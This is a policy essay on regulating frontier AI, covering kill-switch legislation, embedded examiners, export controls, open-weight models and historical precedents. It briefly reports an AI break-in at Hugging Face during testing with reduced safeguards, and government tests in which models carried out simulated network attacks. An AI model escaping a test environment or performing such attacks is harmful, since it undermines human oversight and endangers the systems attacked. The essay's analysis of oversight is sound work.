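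Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a repeat of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might not trigger the emergency power. Without this exclusion, developers would test less, because any alarming result could lead to a shutdown. Congress could keep the exclusion for tests that stay inside the developer's own systems and drop it when a model reaches someone else's. Even then, the emergency power would not work on models whose weights have been published.

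None of the three bills to create a new regulator would override stronger state laws. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned about another plan that would block state laws before the federal system could work. California may act first. In November, a report commissioned by its governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on the recommendations in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Developers complain that separate state rules multiply their costs, but federal rules that might start in mid-2028 are not yet a substitute.

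### Federal examiners and the hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, borrows from the regulation of nuclear sites, biological laboratories and banks. Under the proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

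The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. Under its 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in the lowest of three hazard categories, and 900 grams put it in the next. Officials have no comparable measure for an AI model. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that even cyber and biological abilities have no agreed tests, and that the companies would help the government develop the tests. Biosafety levels, the proposal's other precedent, are a better reply to this objection, because they are useful even though they rest on expert judgement about each germ and the work a laboratory does with it. But a model may have an ability that nobody has tested for, so officials would have to revise its level as new evidence appeared.

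The proposal would place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. The examiners would resemble the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at every nuclear power plant. The proposal also mentions the Pentagon staff who watch weapons production in contractors' factories, but only to contrast that oversight with the lack of outside checks on AI. It does not specify a penalty for refusing an examiner.

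An examiner on site can see a problem and still fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners at an AI company would need a deadline for each correction and the power to delay a release if the company missed it. They would also need enough technical skill to question well-paid researchers. Hiring such examiners is expensive, but affordable for only a handful of companies.

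The proposal would require risk assessments, independent tests and disclosure of known problems for military AI. Contractors could be liable if they knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems. At present, a supplier of military equipment can often avoid liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. The proposal criticises current law for letting companies escape responsibility even for risks they should have foreseen, but its own rule would not clearly cover a company that was merely careless. This limit helps answer the objection that liability would drive companies out of defence work, because an honest and reasonably careful supplier would face little new risk.

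### Independent evidence for the existing review

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes changes to the review under Order 14409 that would not need a new licensing system. Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the test for a covered model and also decides which models meet it. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or a security centre run by MITRE. These centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve a cloud service.

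NIST would also publish criteria, based on what each organisation does, for choosing the trusted partners that get a model early. A power company or hospital network could then check whether it qualified, and outsiders could see if officials passed over an obvious candidate.

The plan would bind only developers that join the voluntary review, and refusing to join would carry no formal penalty. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and expense, but says the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But those staff have other work. If a developer gives the government a model for only 30 days, the centre needs cleared evaluators and finished tests before the model arrives, so the Pentagon would have to pay some evaluators to wait.

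## Whether frontier AI resembles encryption, satellites or chips

Frontier AI includes three products that a government would have to control differently. A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company guards, and customers only send it questions. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. Both run on AI chips, which are physical goods made in a few factories.

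| Technology | Can others copy it? | Makers | Share the state buys | Foreign substitutes | Can the state test it? | Cost and result of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software, to 2000 | Yes, at almost no cost | Many; over 1,000 products by 1996 | Small | Many, but few in wide use | Yes, though a back door can pass | At least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales; slower spread of strong encryption |
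| Communications satellites, 1999 to 2014 | Only over years | A handful | Small for commercial satellites | European satellites | Yes | About $590 million a year in lost sales, by the space industry's own estimate; less help for Chinese rockets |
| Satellite images | Pictures yes, satellites only over years | One at the sharpest resolution in 2001, dozens of operators now | Large | Few in 2001, many in 2026 | Yes | $1.9 million for the first month in 2001, with full effect; many gaps in 2026 |
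| Custom military chips | The design yes, the factory no | One advanced accredited supplier | Under 1% of all chips | More advanced plants in Taiwan | Not for a hidden circuit | Older technology; good secrecy, unproven protection against sabotage |
| Closed frontier models | Only if someone steals the weights | A handful | Small | Open models some months behind | For known abilities, not hidden behaviour | 18 days without Fable 5; tighter safeguards |
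| Open-weight models | Yes, without limit | More than for closed models; Chinese firms lead | Small | The best are already foreign | As for closed models, with full access to the weights | Agencies lost DeepSeek; private use continued |
| AI chips | No | One to three firms at many steps | Small | Slower Chinese chips | For speed, not for a hidden circuit | $4.5 billion loss for Nvidia on one chip; less computing power for China, by a disputed amount |

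An open-weight model is most like the encryption program PGP, and AI chips are most like satellites. A closed model is more like the Starlink service than like PGP or satellite hardware, because the supplier can cut off a customer at any moment without having to take anything back. The government buys too little frontier AI to control its makers by refusing to buy. The government's strongest pressure in 2026 came from export law and from the threat to Anthropic's private business.

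### Grogan's rule

Grogan (2026) makes the broadest historical case for state control in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. He argues that governments end up with authority over every technology that changes the balance of power between states, whoever invented it. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography.

Encryption supports Grogan's rule as he words it, because he limits the rule to "national security applications". The NSA still chooses the algorithms for classified networks and weapons. Everyone else can use what they like, and Grogan concedes that the government lost its fight over civilian encryption. That loss refutes the larger claim that the state ends up controlling the technology itself.

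The narrow rule is a modest one, because every army tries to decide what its own soldiers use. Even then, governments often succeed only in part. Most chips in American weapons come from plants that the Pentagon never accredited, and in 2022 Elon Musk was able to refuse to extend Starlink coverage for a Ukrainian attack. The rule also doesn't justify the June export order on Anthropic, which shut off a product that civilians used for ordinary work.

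Grogan argues, more originally, that open weights increase state control. A government that holds the weights can run a model on an isolated network and adapt it with secret data, and no supplier can withdraw it. He compares this to the key escrow plans of the 1990s. The comparison is weak, because escrow would have given the government access that others lacked, whereas published weights are available to its adversaries too.

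Relying on open weights also means accepting an older level of ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index of AI ability on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 177 days earlier. The best open-weight model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, but it comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot. If the Pentagon insisted on American open weights, it would be about six months behind public closed models. That may be acceptable for summarising reports, but less so for defending a network against someone with a newer model.

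### Enriched uranium or normal technology

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought private laboratories could not protect the technology from China. So far the government has reviewed and restricted private models without taking over their development.

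*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also treats AI as a strategic technology but opposes a secret national project. It argues that rivals could see the project's data centre from orbit and would have strong reasons to sabotage it before the project produced a decisive advantage. The authors call this threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect it to deter any state from racing for a monopoly.

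*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips and the recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the records placed them. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but perhaps not from southern Malaysia.

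Chips are easier to control than uranium in that their production is more concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counted between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries control. Many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three manufacturers. Belfield proposes using this concentration to deny chips to companies that break wider rules, including a requirement to get government approval before large training runs.

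The comparison fails on quantity. The uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink each year, but the computing needed for a given AI ability does. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite an estimate that better methods halve it about every eight months. A model that takes *C* operations to train today would then take

*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

operations after *t* months, or an eighth as many after two years. A training run that now occupies 25,000 chips for four months would need only about 3,100. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival from the leading edge for longer than they can keep any particular dangerous ability out of reach. Belfield acknowledged that large improvements in algorithms would weaken his proposals.

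Analysts disagree about how well existing chip controls have worked. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call them a cautionary tale because China's lag narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says a grey market in chips is growing faster than the enforcement system. But USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, says the controls constrain China to some extent. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

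The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so its narrowing does not show that they did nothing. Some of the shortage is also Beijing's choice. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that when Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials discouraged their laboratories from buying it in order to help domestic chipmakers.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand misuse. They expect attempts to limit who has AI to fail as training gets cheaper, and to concentrate power in a few companies in the meantime.

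Woodward and Rogoyski disagree with *Superintelligence Strategy* most about whether defenders can keep up. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that power and water companies may leave known flaws unrepaired for years, which gives an attacker with capable AI plenty of targets. Woodward and Rogoyski found that AI-assisted attacks had mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing updates, which organisations can fix without any frontier model. Both observations can be true, and together they suggest that delaying a model's release helps only defenders who use the time, so a 30-day review does little for a water company that takes two years to install an update.

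### Copying a model that never leaves the building

Encryption controls suffered because software such as PGP is easy to copy, and nobody could switch off the copies. Closed models do not have this weakness. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that their weights stay on American servers and only access crosses the border. The developer can therefore cut off a user by suspending the account.

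A competitor can still steal a closed model's weights, train its own model on the closed model's answers, or develop the same abilities independently. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* cites a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might use its answers to copy it. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that such attacks make restrictions on publishing weights futile.

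Published attacks have recovered training text and parts of models, which is far less than a working copy of a frontier model. Imitating a model from its answers takes a huge number of questions, and the provider may notice. Independent development of similar models is the bigger problem, because guarding data centres cannot prevent it.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the copying argument applies in full, and users can also train away the safeguards. But running a large model takes far more hardware than running PGP, which worked on a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips.

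Most users of the largest open models therefore rent them from a cloud company, which can check identities, keep logs and limit use. The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, made this point in a July letter that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss. Officials could restrict ordinary users through these cloud companies, but not a foreign state with its own data centre. This also works less well for smaller models, which need less equipment.

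Woodward and Rogoyski argue that restrictions can still be useful because "even if restriction ultimately fails, it fails slowly." American intelligence officials reasoned in much the same way about encryption in the 1990s. For AI, the value of a restriction depends on how many months of delay it provides.

### Chinese open models and the European satellite makers

The Commerce Department issued an order restricting Claude Fable 5 in June. Less than five months later, on 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which let anyone download a model that scored higher overall than Fable 5, according to Raschka's figures.

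The gap is wider for hacking, the ability that worried the department. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the best open-weight model level with the closed models of six or seven months before. A few months can make a large practical difference. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of a July comparison in which British and American government testers gave the earlier Kimi K3 and leading closed models the same tasks, with the closed models' outer safeguards turned off.

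| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component for which the model achieved the most serious kind of attack, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and it was the first open-weight model to complete the whole network attack. An order that kept closed models from foreign users would therefore not have completely denied them this ability.

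Buyers who chose a European satellite over an American one got a product that did much the same job, whereas those who choose an open AI model often get a weaker product at a much lower price. Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune in June that a million tokens of output (several hundred thousand words) cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. DeepSeek's model is a good substitute for Fable 5 when a company is sorting invoices, but a poor one when a bank needs to find flaws in its software before criminals do.

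Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June order helped such rivals. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after Commerce's letter and advertised it as available across borders. A Japanese laboratory promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", which sounds much like the old ITAR-free label. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

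These figures do not show that the order caused the shift. Z.ai must have trained its model well before the letter, and most of the rise on OpenRouter could also have happened before it. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and it misses customers who buy directly from American companies. Low prices probably explain more of the growth than fear of Washington. As with satellites, export controls may have sped up a loss of business that had already begun, and the advertising suggests that competitors expected them to.

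Chinese models are also a less dependable alternative than European satellites were. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The same month, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open models, 179 start-up founders and companies objected, as did a separate coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia. A country can ban the use of an open model, as happened with DeepSeek at American agencies, but it cannot make existing copies stop working. CEPA, a Washington research institute, overstates this when it says that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model.

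The phrase "without the risk of export controls" also leaves out dependence on hardware. A European hospital that runs Kimi on Nvidia chips still relies on an American product, and the US government controls the export of any further chips.

### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

Woodward and Rogoyski find a closer precedent in satellite navigation. The United States let the world use its Global Positioning System (GPS), but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, by as much as 100 metres, and even after that it could deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls a system, even its friends build duplicates, because they never fully believe its assurances.

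The European case supports them best. Moscow and Beijing would have wanted their own military navigation systems whatever Washington promised, and the Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS satellite in 1982. Europe was an ally with access to GPS, yet it went ahead with its own system, Galileo, partly to support its space industry. Galileo was already under way in 2007, when the United States said its future GPS satellites would not have the feature that degraded the civilian signal. Galileo began service in 2016.

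The June shutdown produced similar reactions. In Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

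But an AI version of Galileo would be much harder to keep up to date. A navigation system does the same job for decades, while the hardware and energy cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, or 2.4 times a year since 2016, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. If either rate continued, a country that budgeted for today's frontier would face costs 14 to 43 times as high three years later. They note that growth may be slowing but still consider independent frontier training unrealistic for nearly every country.

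They recommend that governments store open weights at home, with enough computers to run them, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and negotiate guaranteed access to American models. The navigation precedent is therefore a good guide to how allies feel about dependence, but it probably doesn't predict what they will build, because most will arrange this kind of backup instead of developing their own frontier models.

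### Vetting a firm and testing its product

A security clearance helps the government judge whether a company can keep secrets and resist foreign pressure, but it is little evidence of whether the company's product is safe. Grogan tends to conflate the two questions. He argues that AI companies with internationally mobile staff cannot fit into classified work, although the Pentagon's own security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. He contrasts them with SpaceX, which already had years of military contracts when it bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Those contracts are good evidence that SpaceX can protect secrets, but not that xAI's Grok model can identify a target correctly.

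Grogan reports that during the American campaign in Iran, a military system that included Claude suggested and ranked targets in an opening phase that hit roughly 1,000 of them within 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. If 1 per cent of the suggestions had been wrong and nobody had caught them, about ten strikes would have hit the wrong place. Giving security clearance to more of the supplier's engineers would not have prevented those errors, but testing the system and giving officers more time to check its suggestions might have.

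Khlaaf and colleagues argue for separating military AI from commercial models on safety grounds. They say that commercial models give attackers more ways into military systems, and that the personal data in their training material can help an adversary choose targets. Grogan expects a separate military track, but mainly because the state wants control. A separate model under full government control could still make the errors that Khlaaf and colleagues fear, especially if the military adapted it from a commercial model.

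Secrecy does help safety somewhat, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A disloyal employee could also tamper with a model's training. But loyal staff make mistakes too. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face on a decision to reduce the models' safeguards during a test and on poor isolation of the test environment. Their account doesn't suggest that a background check would have prevented it.

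Strict vetting can make a product less safe if it removes the people who know how to test it. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and that a ban on foreign nationals would therefore lock out most of these laboratories' engineers. This probably overstates the loss, because many immigrants have become citizens, but safety teams could still lose a large share of their staff.

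### Who checks the officials

A government that can shut down a product without giving public reasons can use that power to punish a critic as easily as to prevent harm. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials can use measures against AI risk as political leverage over companies. Outsiders could not easily judge the June order because the Commerce Department never published its letter.

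Grogan thinks the threat of exclusion is useful for holding suppliers to account. He points out that the Pentagon accepted limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons from OpenAI the day after it punished Anthropic for similar ones. In his view, the Pentagon's real objection was that Anthropic could change or withdraw its service at will. But OpenAI kept its own safety controls under its agreement, so it too had some say over what its models would do. Amodei thought OpenAI's safeguards were much weaker than Anthropic's, which might explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently. Without a published standard, a third company cannot tell whether it would be treated like OpenAI or like Anthropic.

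Reddie argues that if governments control the use of AI instead of the technology itself, developers become gatekeepers who must judge their customers' intentions. Developers are unelected, and their commercial interests may not match the public's. Grogan is right that a supplier should not have the final say over a lawful military operation, but a government worried about this can buy from another supplier.

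Officials need some freedom to act quickly. A new way around a model's safeguards can appear suddenly, and the evidence may come from an intelligence source. A detailed public threshold would also let a developer stop just short of it. These reasons support a temporary emergency power more strongly than one with no end date.

Courts are too slow to supervise brief orders. The June export order lasted 18 days, while Anthropic waited 17 days for Judge Lin's temporary ruling on its exclusion by the Pentagon and more than five months for her final one. Courts can do more about a lasting exclusion, although the two that heard Anthropic's cases disagreed on whether the Pentagon had violated the company's rights.

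Published criteria would help earlier, because companies could plan around them and allies could object in advance. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to publish the criteria and the procedure, and to preserve access for allied cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. American licences for imaging satellites offer an example to follow, since their restrictions depend on what foreign competitors sell and their strictest conditions expire. Under a similar rule for AI, the government would check whether a freely available model could already do the same harm. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with older models would then have been relevant evidence, and the government would have had to answer it.

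A routine procedure need not stop progress. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that more than 700 generative AI models had completed China's compulsory registration by the end of 2025. That system also enforces censorship, so a routine procedure does not by itself prevent abuse. Preventing abuse also requires criteria limited to real dangers and someone outside the agency who can check how officials apply them.

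In the United States, that probably requires Congress. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a law on AI, the government will keep stretching its export and supply chain powers to cover the technology. The resulting policy is unpredictable for other countries as well. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance.

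Legislation can also make a mistake hard to correct. Satellites stayed on the munitions list for 15 years partly because Congress had put them there by statute, so presidents could not remove them. An emergency power over AI models would be safer if each order lapsed after 30 days unless officials published their reasons and a court or Congress agreed to extend it. The June order would have fit within that limit, but a longer one would have been much harder to keep in force on the basis of an unpublished letter.
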